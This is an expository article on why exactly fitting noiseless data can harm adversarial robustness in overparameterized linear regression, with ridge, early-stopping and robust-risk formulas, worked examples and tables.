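# When fitting noiseless data exactly harms robustness in high-dimensional linear models

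## Exact fitting, perturbed inputs and the question of noise

A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and summing the results. A model with more weights than training examples can usually fit every training label exactly, and statisticians call an estimator that does so an interpolator. Textbooks long warned against exact fits, mainly because real labels contain errors, which an exact fit reproduces along with the signal. From about 2018, many theorists found that this warning was overstated for models whose weights far outnumber the examples. Most of them measured error on unaltered test inputs from the same source as the training inputs.

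Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied linear models on test inputs that are each moved a short distance in the direction that hurts the prediction most. They proved that a model that fits the training data exactly can do worse on these inputs than one that stops short of an exact fit. This can happen even if every training label is correct, so fitting label errors cannot explain it.

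### A linear model with too few examples

Suppose each input x is a list of d numbers and its true value is y = ⟨θ*, x⟩, the sum of the products of its entries with the true weights θ*. A learner has n training examples and does not know θ*. Fitting the examples exactly means solving n linear equations in d unknowns. When d is larger than n, the equations have infinitely many solutions, which form a flat space of dimension d − n if no training input is a linear combination of the others. The true weights θ* are one of these solutions, but the training data cannot be used to tell them apart from the others. The overparameterization ratio γ = d/n is the number of unknowns per equation.

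The usual choice among the exact fits is the minimum-norm interpolator, the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. It is the orthogonal projection of θ* onto the span of the training inputs. It matches θ* within that span and has no component orthogonal to it, because such a component would increase the norm without improving the fit.

A worked example with two features and one training input illustrates this (the numbers are calculated here, not reported results). Let the true weights be θ* = (1, 0), so that only the first feature matters, and let the training input be (0.6, 0.8), with label 0.6. Every pair of weights on a certain straight line fits this example exactly, including (1, 0), and the shortest such pair is (0.36, 0.48). It gives the first feature about a third of its true weight and gives the irrelevant second feature a larger weight than the first. The label contains no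 error, so the wrong weights come from having too little data to tell the two features apart.

Ridge regression prevents an exact fit by minimizing the average squared training error plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², which grows with the length of the weight vector. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator. With λ = 1, the example above gives weights of (0.18, 0.24), and the model predicts 0.3 on its one training input instead of 0.6.

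Early stopping has a similar effect without a penalty. Gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero weights, only adds multiples of the training inputs, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span. The minimum-norm interpolator is the only interpolator in that space, and gradient descent converges to it if the step size is suitably small. In the example, the path is a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.36, 0.48), and its midpoint, (0.18, 0.24), is the ridge solution for λ = 1. With many training examples, the gradient descent and ridge paths differ but are still closely related.

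### Standard risk, robust risk and two kinds of perturbation

The standard risk R is the expected test error on unperturbed inputs. Donhauser and colleagues measure this error as the squared difference between the model's prediction and the true value for regression, and as the share of wrong labels for classification. They draw the features from an isotropic Gaussian distribution, so the features are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. The standard risk in regression is then the squared distance between the learned weights and θ*. In the example, it is 0.64 for the exact fit, 0.73 for the ridge solution and 1 for a model that always predicts zero.

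The robust risk is the expected error when each test input is perturbed, within a budget ε, to make the error as large as possible. The budget may limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation (an ℓ2 budget) or the change in any single feature (an ℓ∞ budget, common for images, where it limits the change in each pixel).

A perturbation is consistent if it leaves the true value of a point unchanged. In the two-feature example, the true value equals the first feature, so changing only the second feature is consistent, while any change to the first is inconsistent. If the prediction is still compared with the original value, a change of 0.4 in the first feature makes even the true weights wrong by 0.4. Under consistent perturbations the true weights never err, so a model with zero robust risk exists, and any robust risk above zero comes from the estimator.

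If an attacker can move test points north or south by up to 0.4, the exact fit's prediction shifts by up to 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192 in the direction that increases the error. The ridge solution's prediction shifts half as much. Averaged over Gaussian test points, the robust risk is about 0.92 for the exact fit and 0.87 for the ridge solution (calculated from the closed formula of Donhauser and colleagues). The penalty makes the model worse on ordinary inputs but better on attacked ones. An example with one training point in two dimensions doesn't prove anything about large models, but it already shows how the high-dimensional result arises, since the model puts weight on an irrelevant direction and the attacker can move inputs along it.

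In a linear model, the consistent perturbations are those orthogonal to θ*. Donhauser and colleagues credit this restriction to *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), which defines a perturbation as consistent when it leaves the distribution of labels unchanged. The two conditions are equivalent when y = ⟨θ*, x⟩. Raghunathan and colleagues compared minimum-norm fits of a noiseless training set with and without correctly labelled, perturbed copies of its inputs added. Adding the copies could raise the standard risk, because determining the weights in one direction can increase their error in another. This cannot happen when the inputs are isotropic. Both fits interpolate, so the comparison left open whether an estimator that does not interpolate would be more robust than either.

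### Why regularization came to look redundant

Around 2019 to 2021, most theorists would have guessed that exact fitting would do no harm, at least for large d/n. The guess rested on double descent. If the labels contain errors, the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator rises to a peak near d = n, the interpolation threshold, and then falls as d/n grows. Close to the threshold there is barely one exact fit, and it may need enormous weights to match every faulty label. With many more dimensions, exact fits with small weights become available and the errors do less harm. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler named this favourable case benign overfitting in a 2020 paper on linear regression. A ridge penalty plainly helps at the peak, but there seemed to be little left for it to improve when d/n is much larger.

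Donhauser and colleagues cite three papers from 2020 and 2021, one of them by Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez, on highly overparameterized settings where the best ridge penalty is zero or even negative. The reasoning is that many weak features can act as a ridge penalty by themselves. A positive explicit penalty then shrinks weights that are already too short, while a negative one, which rewards long weights, restores some of their length.

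With noiseless labels and isotropic inputs, a ridge penalty cannot reduce the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator. The interpolator agrees with θ* on the span of the training inputs. Outside that span, it has zero weight, and so does every ridge solution, so a penalty can only add error within the span. Donhauser and colleagues describe the same intuition and say that their robust results contradict it. The argument is sound for standard risk, which weights errors parallel and orthogonal to θ* equally, but a consistent attack exploits only the orthogonal error.

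Much of this belief has since held up for standard risk. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, review work showing that interpolators can reach the best possible rate of convergence when estimating smooth functions from noisy data. They then prove that this is no longer true under perturbed test inputs, where an estimator that fits the training labels too closely cannot reach the best robust rate. However, the extra term in their bound for interpolators comes from label errors and vanishes when the labels are perfect, so the theorem does not show whether exact fitting harms robustness on noiseless data.

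Theorists now also recognise a category between harmless and harmful exact fits, called tempered overfitting, in which the error settles at a moderate level above the best achievable one. The standard example is one-nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the label of the closest training example. With plenty of noisy data, its error rate approaches roughly twice the lowest achievable rate.

Even on unperturbed inputs with perfect labels, exact fitting can require more training examples than necessary when the features are not isotropic. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies test inputs with one strong direction, whose variance s is well above that of every other direction, and labels that depend only on the strong direction. The minimum-norm interpolator starts to predict well at around d/s training examples, while the best predictor that can be built from the training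 inputs needs only about d/s². For d = 50,000 and s = 100, these thresholds are 500 and 5. With 500 examples, the interpolator has a test error of 0.2525, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. The best predictor reaches the same error with about 15 examples.

The better predictor in this model overshoots the training labels. Its weight vector has a larger norm than the interpolator's, so a ridge penalty would move the model the wrong way. This result agrees better with the papers on negative penalties than with the older advice to shrink the weights. Ranade and Sahai heavily idealize the training inputs, making their irrelevant parts exactly perpendicular to one another, but report that the effect persists with Gaussian data in a companion paper. They also find that error on random test points can become low well before sensitivity to label-preserving attacks does, since an attacker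 can align the perturbation with the weights that remain on irrelevant features.

### Robust overfitting in deep networks

The theory of exact fitting grew out of the deep learning practice of training large networks for as long as is practical. This practice failed in adversarial training, which replaces each training input with a version perturbed to maximize the loss, then updates the weights on it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked the robust test error of such networks throughout training. It fell until shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, then rose while the robust error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting.

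Rice and colleagues found it on four image collections: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in ten and a hundred classes) and ImageNet. The table gives the robust test error in percent under ℓ∞ attacks. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so most people would not notice a change within a budget of 8/255.

| Data | Budget per pixel | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
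|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The damage on the smaller datasets was milder under ℓ2 attacks, where the error rose from 28.4% to 31.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.2% to 26.4% on SVHN.

The lowest error in such a table slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, because the stopping point is chosen using the test set. Rice and colleagues checked this by holding back 1,000 training images and using them to decide when to stop. The resulting network had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% when the stopping point was chosen on the test set, so the selection effect was tiny. They also reported that plain adversarial training with early stopping could match the gains of almost all the newer methods of the time. The published result for one of those methods, TRADES,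 itself came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end on CIFAR-10, its robust test error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

Two of their other findings bear on linear models. Widening the network lowered the robust test error along a double-descent curve, but longer training raised it at every width. Extra parameters and longer training thus had opposite effects, although theorists had tended to treat both as model complexity. The second finding is that an ℓ2 penalty on the weights, the network counterpart of ridge regression, left the final robust error at 55.2% even at its best setting, well above the error with early stopping. The two methods are closely related in linear regression, but that relationship may not carry over to networks.

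*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting still occurs on CIFAR-10, where it is severe for a perturbation budget of 8/255 and less pronounced for 2/255. The paper lists data augmentation and methods that favour flat regions of the loss among the remedies. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes the gap between robust training error and robust test error as a persistent challenge and cites several competing explanations, some based on training dynamics and others on what a network of a given size can express.

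### Blaming the labels

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal et al., 2020) linked label noise, an obvious candidate cause, to the vulnerability of interpolating models. A classifier that fits a mislabelled training image exactly gives the wrong answer at that image. This may barely reduce accuracy on unperturbed test images, since hardly any of them coincide with the mislabelled image, but an attacker can perturb a correctly classified test image within reach of it to get the same wrong answer. The number of mislabelled images that can be exploited this way grows with the training set.

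*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that, with a large enough sample, a model that exactly fits randomly mislabelled data must be vulnerable to perturbed inputs. In the paper's experiments, however, the labelling mistakes that people really make did less harm than mistakes made uniformly at random, which suggests that the problem is less severe in practice.

*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) attributes overfitting more broadly to problematic training examples. On that view, some images are so hard or atypical that fitting them under attack damages the rest of the model, and removing them should prevent most of the overfitting. The 2025 work on cross-class features still lists label noise among the leading explanations.

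Donhauser and colleagues accepted that noise increases the robust risk of exact fitting. Robust risk magnifies estimation errors, including those caused by noisy labels, so regularization helps for that reason alone. They asked whether regularization still helps without noise, and first tested this on real images.

They used only the handwritten ones and threes in MNIST, which few people would confuse. They then trained three small networks, with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units, and removed every image that any of the three took more than 100 epochs to fit. Images that are slow to fit are often mislabelled or badly drawn, so this is much the same cleaning one would do under the bad-data explanation. From the remaining images they drew 2,000 and trained new networks with a single hidden layer, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate not tuned on test data. To estimate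 the robust test error, they attacked each test image with ten gradient steps inside an ℓ∞ budget.

The early-stopped networks still had higher robust accuracy than the fully trained ones. Donhauser and colleagues plot this gain for networks with up to 10,000 hidden units, on both the cleaned and the original images. The plot's scale ends at 0.05, so the gain was at most about five percentage points. Rice and colleagues measured a gain of eight points with adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, a much harder task.

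The experiment is suggestive but weak evidence that noise is not needed. The gain is the difference between the best and final values on the test curve, so it cannot be negative, and some of it may be luck. The size of the attack is missing from the description of the set-up, which makes the five-point gain hard to interpret. The cleaning also used only a proxy for noise, so a faulty image that all three networks fitted quickly would have stayed in the data. Donhauser and colleagues claim only that the cleaned data are "arguably devoid of noise".

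Pruning cannot guarantee that a set of photographs or scans is free of noise. With synthetic data, the experimenter knows the labels are noiseless because each is computed from a known θ*. In that setting, Donhauser and colleagues found the same loss of robustness in ridge regression and in adversarially trained logistic regression, and for linear models they also derived its size.

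## Ridge regression under worst-case consistent perturbations

For linear regression, Donhauser and colleagues give the true weights θ* length 1 and each of the d Gaussian features variance 1, so a model that always predicts zero has a standard risk of 1. The learner fits ridge regression to n unperturbed, correctly labelled examples. At test time, an attacker adds to each input a consistent perturbation δ, which is orthogonal to θ* and has Euclidean length at most ε. Because the Gaussian distribution is rotationally symmetric, the results are the same whether θ* has one nonzero entry or thousands.

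### A formula for the robust risk

Let θ be any learned weight vector. Its error on an unperturbed input x is e = ⟨θ − θ*, x⟩. A consistent perturbation δ adds ⟨θ, δ⟩ to the prediction, and only the component of θ orthogonal to θ* contributes to this inner product. That component has squared length P, so the attacker can shift the prediction by at most ε√P, using a perturbation of length ε that points along the component or directly against it. The attacker picks the direction that increases the existing error, so the worst-case error is |e| + ε√P.

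Squaring it gives e² + 2ε√P·|e| + ε²P, which has to be averaged over the test inputs. The error e is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian features, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and variance ‖θ − θ*‖². This variance is the standard risk R. The average of e² is then R, and the average of |e| is √(2/π)·√R, or about 0.8√R. The result is Lemma A.1 of the paper:

robust risk = R + 2ε√(2/π)·√(RP) + ε²P

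The middle term usually accounts for most of the error the attack adds, since it scales with ε and the last term scales with ε², which is smaller when ε is small. The middle term is proportional to the product of the error the model already makes and the shift the attacker can add.

Donhauser and colleagues note that a similar formula was already known for inconsistent perturbations, where δ can point in any direction. In that formula, the full length ‖θ‖ replaces √P, so even the true weights have a robust risk of ε² instead of zero.

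### The exact fit is short and points the wrong way

On noiseless data, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of θ* onto the span of the training inputs, so its error is the part of θ* outside that span. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves this in a lemma for general inputs. With isotropic Gaussian inputs, the span is a random n-dimensional subspace of ℝ^d, which on average contains a share n/d = 1/γ of the squared length of any fixed vector. For large d and n, the squared length of the interpolator is therefore close to 1/γ, and its standard risk is close to 1 − 1/γ. Hastie and colleagues prove both limits without assuming Gaussian inputs, requiring only independent features with mean zero, equal variance and slightly more than four finite moments.

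The exact fit is already shorter than θ*, and for γ = 4 it has half the length. The usual explanation for why ridge penalties help, that they shrink weights that have grown too large, therefore can't apply here. A ridge penalty shortens the fit further, which would only make things worse if length were all that mattered.

The trouble is the direction. A projection meets the leftover part of θ* at a right angle, so the inner product of the interpolator with θ* equals the interpolator's own squared length, 1/γ. This is how much of the true weight the model recovers. Subtracting its square from the squared length leaves the orthogonal component:

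P = 1/γ − 1/γ² = (1/γ)(1 − 1/γ)

The same right angle puts the interpolator on the sphere that has θ* as its diameter. No point of this sphere is more than half a unit from the diameter, so P never exceeds 1/4, which it reaches at γ = 2. The two-feature example with weights (0.36, 0.48) is consistent with this geometry, since its squared length is 0.36 and its orthogonal component has squared length 0.36 × 0.64 ≈ 0.23.

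For larger γ the orthogonal component shrinks, but the recovered part of θ* shrinks faster. The squared length of the orthogonal component is γ − 1 times that of the recovered part, so the two are equally long at γ = 2, and at γ = 8 the orthogonal component is about 2.6 times as long. A consistent attack acts only through the orthogonal component. Standard risk also counts this component, but adds it to the error from underweighting θ*, and that error is much the larger of the two when γ is large.

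These results concern only the interpolator that gradient descent from zero finds. They matter in practice because gradient descent is how such models are often fit. θ* also interpolates the noiseless data, and its robust risk is zero. Peng and Yang point out that results of this kind depend heavily on the data distribution and the linear model, and do not rule out other interpolators that are more robust.

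### The limit for large d and n

Theorem 3.1 of Donhauser and colleagues extends the calculation to any ridge penalty λ > 0 and to labels with Gaussian noise of variance σ². As d and n grow with d/n → γ, the robust risk of the ridge estimate converges to the formula of Lemma A.1 with these two quantities in it:

R = λ²m′(−λ) + σ²γ(m(−λ) − λm′(−λ))

P = R − (λm(−λ))²

The convergence holds with probability one over the draw of the training data. As λ → 0, the limits approach those of the minimum-norm interpolator.

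The function m, from random matrix theory, is defined from the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix of the training inputs. These d eigenvalues measure how much the inputs vary along d perpendicular directions, and at least d − n of them are zero when d is larger than n. For large d and n, their histogram approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. The value m(−λ) is the average of 1/(s + λ) over eigenvalues s from this law, and the derivative m′(−λ) is the average of 1/(s + λ)².

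The proof starts from the closed form of the ridge solution, which without noise gives an error vector θ* − θ equal to λ times the inverse of (sample covariance + λI), applied to θ*. Since θ* is fixed and the eigenvectors of the sample covariance point in random directions, θ* spreads evenly over them. Its quadratic forms with this inverse then converge to plain averages over the eigenvalues. The squared length of the error vector converges to λ²m′(−λ), and its component along θ* converges to λm(−λ). By Pythagoras, P is the first limit minus the square of the second. Hastie and colleagues had proved the main limits for the risk averaged over the label noise. Donhauser and colleagues had to show that they also hold for a single draw of the noise.

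The appendix incorrectly gives 1/(γ(γ − 1)) as the limit of m(−λ) as λ → 0 when γ > 1. In this case m(−λ) diverges because many eigenvalues are zero. The stated value is the limit of m(−λ) − λm′(−λ), the factor that multiplies the noise. With that correction, the theorem still holds, and the noise adds σ²/(γ − 1) to the standard risk of the interpolator, as in Hastie and colleagues.

For σ = 0 everything reduces to elementary functions. Write

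D = √(λ² + 2(γ + 1)λ + (γ − 1)²)

The parallel error, which is the amount by which the learned weights fall short of θ* along its own direction, is

λm(−λ) = (γ − 1 − λ + D)/(2γ)

and the other two quantities are

R = [γ − 1 + D − λ(λ + γ + 1)/D]/(2γ)

P = R − (λm(−λ))²

D² is the product of λ + (√γ − 1)² and λ + (√γ + 1)², where (√γ − 1)² and (√γ + 1)² are the smallest and largest nonzero eigenvalues in the limit. A penalty well below the smallest barely changes the exact fit, and one well above the largest removes most of it. At λ = 0 the formulas give R = 1 − 1/γ and P = (1/γ)(1 − 1/γ), the values for the exact fit.

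Donhauser and colleagues compared these limits with simulations at n = 1,000 and ε = 0.4. They ran gradient descent from zero for 2,000 steps, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 250 because training was unstable at large d/n. The simulated risks closely matched the predicted curves. They computed each fitted model's risk from the closed formula instead of attacking sampled test points, so the comparison tests the random-matrix limits but not the attack formula, which is exact for Gaussian inputs. The check is easy to repeat with the public code from Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues, as each run takes seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor.

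Donhauser and colleagues explain why training on perturbed inputs, instead of adding a penalty, doesn't help to compare exact fits with regularized ones. If the training perturbations are consistent, generating them requires knowing the direction of θ*, and training then recovers θ*. If they are inconsistent, the training loss for each example becomes (|yᵢ − ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩| + ε‖θ‖)². No nonzero weight vector can make this zero, so there is no exact fit to study. Expanding the square gives squared error, a ridge penalty with λ = ε² and a cross term, so this training behaves much like ridge regression.

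### Why a small penalty always lowers the robust risk

Along each data direction, ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the interpolator's weight. A small λ therefore adds an error proportional to λ within the span of the training inputs. This new error meets the interpolator's existing one, which lies outside the span, at a right angle, so their squared lengths add, and the standard risk rises only in proportion to λ². Expanding the formulas for small λ gives

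R ≈ 1 − 1/γ + λ²/(γ − 1)³

P ≈ (γ − 1 − 2λ)/γ²

P falls in proportion to λ itself. The squared parallel error rises at the same time, also by 2λ/γ², and in the standard risk the two changes cancel. The attack adds extra weight to P only, and this breaks the tie. At λ = 0 the slope of the robust risk is

−(2/γ²)·(ε² + ε√(2γ/π))

which is negative for every ε > 0 and every γ > 1. In this model some positive penalty therefore always beats the exact fit on attacked inputs, however weak the attack. Halving ε roughly halves the slope when ε is small, so a weak attack also leaves little to gain.

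Donhauser and colleagues explain the benefit of a ridge penalty a little differently. They write that the orthogonal error falls faster than the parallel error rises, and that the attack weights the orthogonal error more heavily. The first claim is true of the lengths of the two errors near λ = 0 if γ is above 2, but it isn't true of their squares, which enter the risk. If it were, a ridge penalty would lower the standard risk too. The benefit therefore comes entirely from the extra weight on the orthogonal error.

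With γ = 4 and ε = 0.4, a penalty of λ = 0.1 raises the standard risk from 0.7500 to 0.7503 and lowers the robust risk from 1.019 to 1.010. The gain is about 27 times the cost. (These figures, and the others in this section for particular values of γ and λ, are calculations from the formulas above. Donhauser and colleagues present their results as curves.)

Donhauser and colleagues chose the ridge penalty λ for their plots using the true robust risk, and note that practitioners would use cross-validation, which measures error on held-out examples. But with noiseless labels and ordinary held-out inputs, cross-validation on prediction error would favour λ → 0, the worst end of the range for robustness. A learner would need to estimate P instead. In this model, that is possible without knowing θ*, because the average product of label and prediction on held-out examples estimates the inner product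 of θ with θ*, and the learner already knows the length of θ. This estimate depends on the features being independent with equal variance.

### Why the argument needs equal variances

The cancellation in the standard risk is specific to test inputs that vary equally in all directions. Otherwise, error matters more in some directions than in others, and the risk is no longer the sum of the squared lengths of the old error outside the span and the new error within it.

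In the two-feature example, the true weights are (1, 0), the exact fit is (0.36, 0.48), and a ridge penalty shrinks both learned weights by the same factor. If the features have variances v₁ and v₂ on test inputs, the standard risk of weights (w₁, w₂) is v₁(1 − w₁)² + v₂w₂². At the exact fit, this risk changes at a rate proportional to v₂ − v₁ as the weights shrink or grow, so the rate is zero when the variances are equal. If the irrelevant second feature has twice the variance of the first (v₁ = 1, v₂ = 2), halving the weights lowers the standard risk from 0.87 to 0.79. If the variances are swapped, halving the weights raises it from 1.05 to 1.40.

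Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, prove the general version of this for training and test inputs from the same distribution. They allow the input variances to be unequal and the true weights to be larger in some directions than in others. If the signal is strongest where the inputs vary most, a small positive penalty raises the noiseless standard risk to first order, and the best penalty is negative. If the signal is strongest where the inputs vary least, a positive penalty lowers the standard risk even without label noise. The first-order effect vanishes if the signal is spread evenly over the directions of different variance or if all the variances are equal.

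The other half of the argument still holds. For any training inputs, a small ridge penalty lowers P in proportion to λ, provided θ* is neither inside their span nor orthogonal to it. When the signal lies in the low-variance directions, the penalty improves both standard and robust risk, so the attack is not needed to explain why regularization helps. When the signal lies in the high-variance directions, the penalty worsens R and improves P, both to first order in λ. If the attack is weak enough, the change in R outweighs the change in P, and the exact fit is more robust than a fit with a small positive penalty. Donhauser and colleagues say that their theorem extends to more general covariance matrices. This is true of the risk formula, but not of the conclusion that ridge always helps.

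*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) studies ridge regression when test inputs come from a different distribution than training inputs. It finds that a negative penalty can be optimal even if the training inputs are isotropic, when the test variance is larger in the directions that carry the signal. A consistent attack does roughly the opposite. The sum R + ε²P, which leaves out the cross term of Lemma A.1, is exactly the standard risk on test inputs whose variance is 1 along θ* and 1 + ε² in every direction orthogonal to it. The attack thus acts partly like a shift that adds variance where there is no signal, which favours a positive penalty.

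### What the gain costs

The table gives the risks for ε = 0.4 at three overparameterization ratios. The ridge penalties are close to those that minimize the robust risk.

| γ | Model | Standard risk R | Orthogonal component P | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | exact fit | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.766 |
| 2 | ridge, λ = 0.2 | 0.517 | 0.188 | 0.746 |
| 4 | exact fit | 0.750 | 0.188 | 1.019 |
| 4 | ridge, λ = 3.5 | 0.817 | 0.051 | 0.955 |
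| 8 | exact fit | 0.875 | 0.109 | 1.090 |
| 8 | ridge, λ = 57 | 0.972 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| any | zero predictor | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best penalty grows quickly with γ, which agrees with Donhauser and colleagues' observation that more overparameterized models need stronger regularization. At γ = 2, it is about equal to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, 0.17. At γ = 8, it is nearly four times the largest eigenvalue, 14.7, so the ridge model keeps at most a fifth of the interpolator's weight along any direction.

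At γ = 2, the best ridge penalty makes the model only slightly more robust and slightly raises its standard risk. The attack raises the exact fit's error from 0.500 to 0.766, and the penalty removes 0.020 of this increase, about 7%. The standard risk rises by 0.017, and the model still explains 48% of the variation in the labels, compared with 50% for the exact fit.

At γ = 4, ridge regression reduces robust risk more, but it also increases standard risk more. The exact fit explains 25% of the variation on unperturbed inputs, and the ridge fit explains 18%. A smaller penalty of λ = 1 gives a robust risk of 0.971 and a standard risk of 0.766. That is three quarters of the available reduction in robust risk for about a quarter of the increase in standard risk, so someone who cares about both would probably choose it.

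At ε = 0.4, the exact fit does worse under attack than the zero predictor, which ignores its input, for every γ above roughly 3.6. At γ = 4, regularization brings the robust risk below the zero predictor's risk of 1, but only to 0.955. The largest improvement in the table is at γ = 8, from 1.090 to 0.999, but nearly all of it comes from shrinking the predictions toward zero. The ridge model there explains under 3% of the variation on ordinary inputs and beats the zero predictor under attack by only 0.0014.

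Beyond a certain γ even this small advantage disappears. With a very large penalty, the ridge solution is close to 1/λ times the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples. This average has a component of about 1 along θ*. Each of its other d − 1 entries, in axes perpendicular to θ*, is an average of n terms with mean zero and variance 1, so their squares add up to about d/n = γ. Compared with predicting zero, a small model of this kind lowers the standard risk by 2/λ to first order. The attack adds 2ε√(2/π)·√γ/λ. The second amount is larger when

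γ > π/(2ε²)

which is about 9.8 for ε = 0.4. Above this ratio, a small nonzero ridge fit is worse than predicting zero. At γ = 10 the robust risk is 1.096 for the exact fit, 1.039 for λ = 5 and 1.003 for λ = 50, and it approaches 1 from above as the penalty grows.

Slightly further out, once γ exceeds 1 + π/(2ε²), or about 10.8 at ε = 0.4, every ridge fit has a higher robust risk than the zero predictor. The robust risk is convex in the weights, so once it starts to rise on the straight line from zero through a fitted model, it keeps rising. It rises from the start if the squared norm of the model's component orthogonal to θ* is more than π/(2ε²) times that of its component along θ*. This ratio is γ − 1 for the exact fit and no smaller for any ridge fit, because a ridge penalty shrinks some data directions more than others, and uneven shrinking can only increase the ratio.

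The threshold is about 39 at ε = 0.2, so a model with 20 times as many features as examples can still benefit from its data. At ε = 1, the threshold drops to about 1.6.

Ridge regularization reliably improves on the robust risk of the exact fit in this model, which is all the paper claims, but the regularized model is not necessarily robust. With so few examples, the learner cannot tell most of θ* from the irrelevant directions. A penalty cannot supply the missing information and can only make the model rely less on what it has learned. This is a reasonable trade for moderate γ, but for large γ and ε = 0.4, the best penalty shrinks the coefficients to zero.

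### The same comparison with noisy labels

Donhauser and colleagues also plotted the case σ² = 0.2, where the variance of the label noise is a fifth of the variance of the true values. In this case, a ridge penalty lowers the robust risk even far beyond the interpolation threshold, where earlier work had found that noise has a negligible effect on the standard risk.

Noise adds σ²/(γ − 1) to both R and P for the exact fit, and both increases raise the robust risk. At γ = 2 and ε = 0.4, a penalty of λ = 1.3 reduces the robust risk from 1.130 for the exact fit to 0.861. It also lowers the standard risk, from 0.700 to 0.661. The 0.27 reduction in robust risk is nearly fourteen times the reduction without noise at the same γ, so most of the harm to robustness here comes from fitting noise.

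At γ = 8, by contrast, the exact fit has a robust risk of 1.151 with noise and 1.090 without. The best ridge fit lowers both to about 1, so roughly 60% of the improvement remains when the labels are noiseless.

For signals with no preferred direction, the best penalty for the standard risk is γ divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, a 2018 result by Dobriban and Wager that Patil and colleagues cite. For σ² = 0.2 and γ = 2 this is 0.4, and it goes to zero as the noise does. The best penalty for the robust risk is larger, about 1.3, and is still about 0.2 when there is no noise.

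## Early stopping and plain rescaling in linear regression

Like a ridge penalty, stopping gradient descent early or multiplying the finished interpolator by a constant below 1 avoids an exact fit. On noiseless data, all three methods differ from the exact fit only in how much of the true weights θ* they leave unlearned, and in which directions. The figures below for early stopping and rescaling are calculated from the robust-risk formula in the previous section and are not reported results.

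### How much of θ* each method leaves unlearned

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. On the squared loss with noiseless labels, the weights θ change at the rate Σ̂(θ* − θ), where Σ̂ is the sample covariance matrix of the training inputs. The error θ* − θ therefore decays exponentially. Starting from zero, the weights at time t are

θ_t = (I − exp(−tΣ̂))θ*

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the gradient flow solution for arbitrary labels and bound its distance from gradient descent, where k steps of size η correspond to time t = ηk.

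Along an eigenvector of Σ̂ with eigenvalue s, each method leaves a fraction g(s) of the true weight unlearned:

| Method | Unlearned fraction g(s) |
|---|---|
| ridge with penalty λ | λ/(s + λ) |
| gradient flow stopped at time t | exp(−ts) |
| exact fit | 1 if s = 0, otherwise 0 |

All three have g(0) = 1, because the training inputs do not vary in those directions and the labels contain no information about them.

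The averaging step in the proof for ridge works for any such fraction g. With isotropic Gaussian inputs and large d and n, the standard risk approaches the mean of g² over the eigenvalues, and the parallel error approaches the mean of g. Therefore

R = mean of g²

P = mean of g² − (mean of g)² = variance of g

For ridge regression, the two means are λ²m′(−λ) and λm(−λ), which gives the noiseless case of Donhauser and colleagues' theorem. For the exact fit, g is 1 on a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues and 0 on the rest, so its variance is (1/γ)(1 − 1/γ), as before.

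A consistent attack therefore exploits differences in how much a method leaves unlearned in each direction. If a method left the same fraction unlearned in every direction, its weights would be a multiple of θ*, and no consistent perturbation could shift its predictions. The exact fit is as uneven as possible, since it learns everything in some directions and nothing in the others. No method can learn anything in directions where the inputs do not vary, so the only way to make g more even is to learn less in the remaining directions.

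### Why stopping a little early helps

Suppose gradient flow has run long enough that only a small fraction exp(−ts) remains unlearned in each direction with eigenvalue s > 0. Let q be the sum, over these directions, of exp(−ts) times the squared coordinate of θ*. Compared with the exact fit, the parallel error is larger by q. The standard risk is larger by the same sum with exp(−2ts) in place of exp(−ts), which is at most q·exp(−t·s_min), where s_min is the smallest positive eigenvalue.

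The parallel error of the exact fit equals its standard risk R₀. Squaring R₀ + q instead of R₀ lowers P by about 2R₀q. The rise in R is smaller than this drop by a factor of at least 2R₀·exp(t·s_min), which grows without limit as t increases. For any budget ε > 0, every sufficiently late stopping time therefore gives a lower robust risk than training to convergence.

Like the argument for a small ridge penalty, this one assumes isotropic Gaussian test inputs and a θ* that is neither in the span of the training inputs nor orthogonal to it. The condition on θ* holds with probability one when the training inputs are Gaussian and there are fewer examples than features. The numbers of features and examples need not be large.

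At γ = 4 and ε = 0.4, stopping at t = 1 raises the standard risk from 0.750 to 0.753 and lowers the robust risk from 1.019 to 1.005. At that time, gradient flow still has about 0.01% of the weight left to learn in the direction where the inputs vary most (s = 9) and 37% in the direction where they vary least (s = 1).

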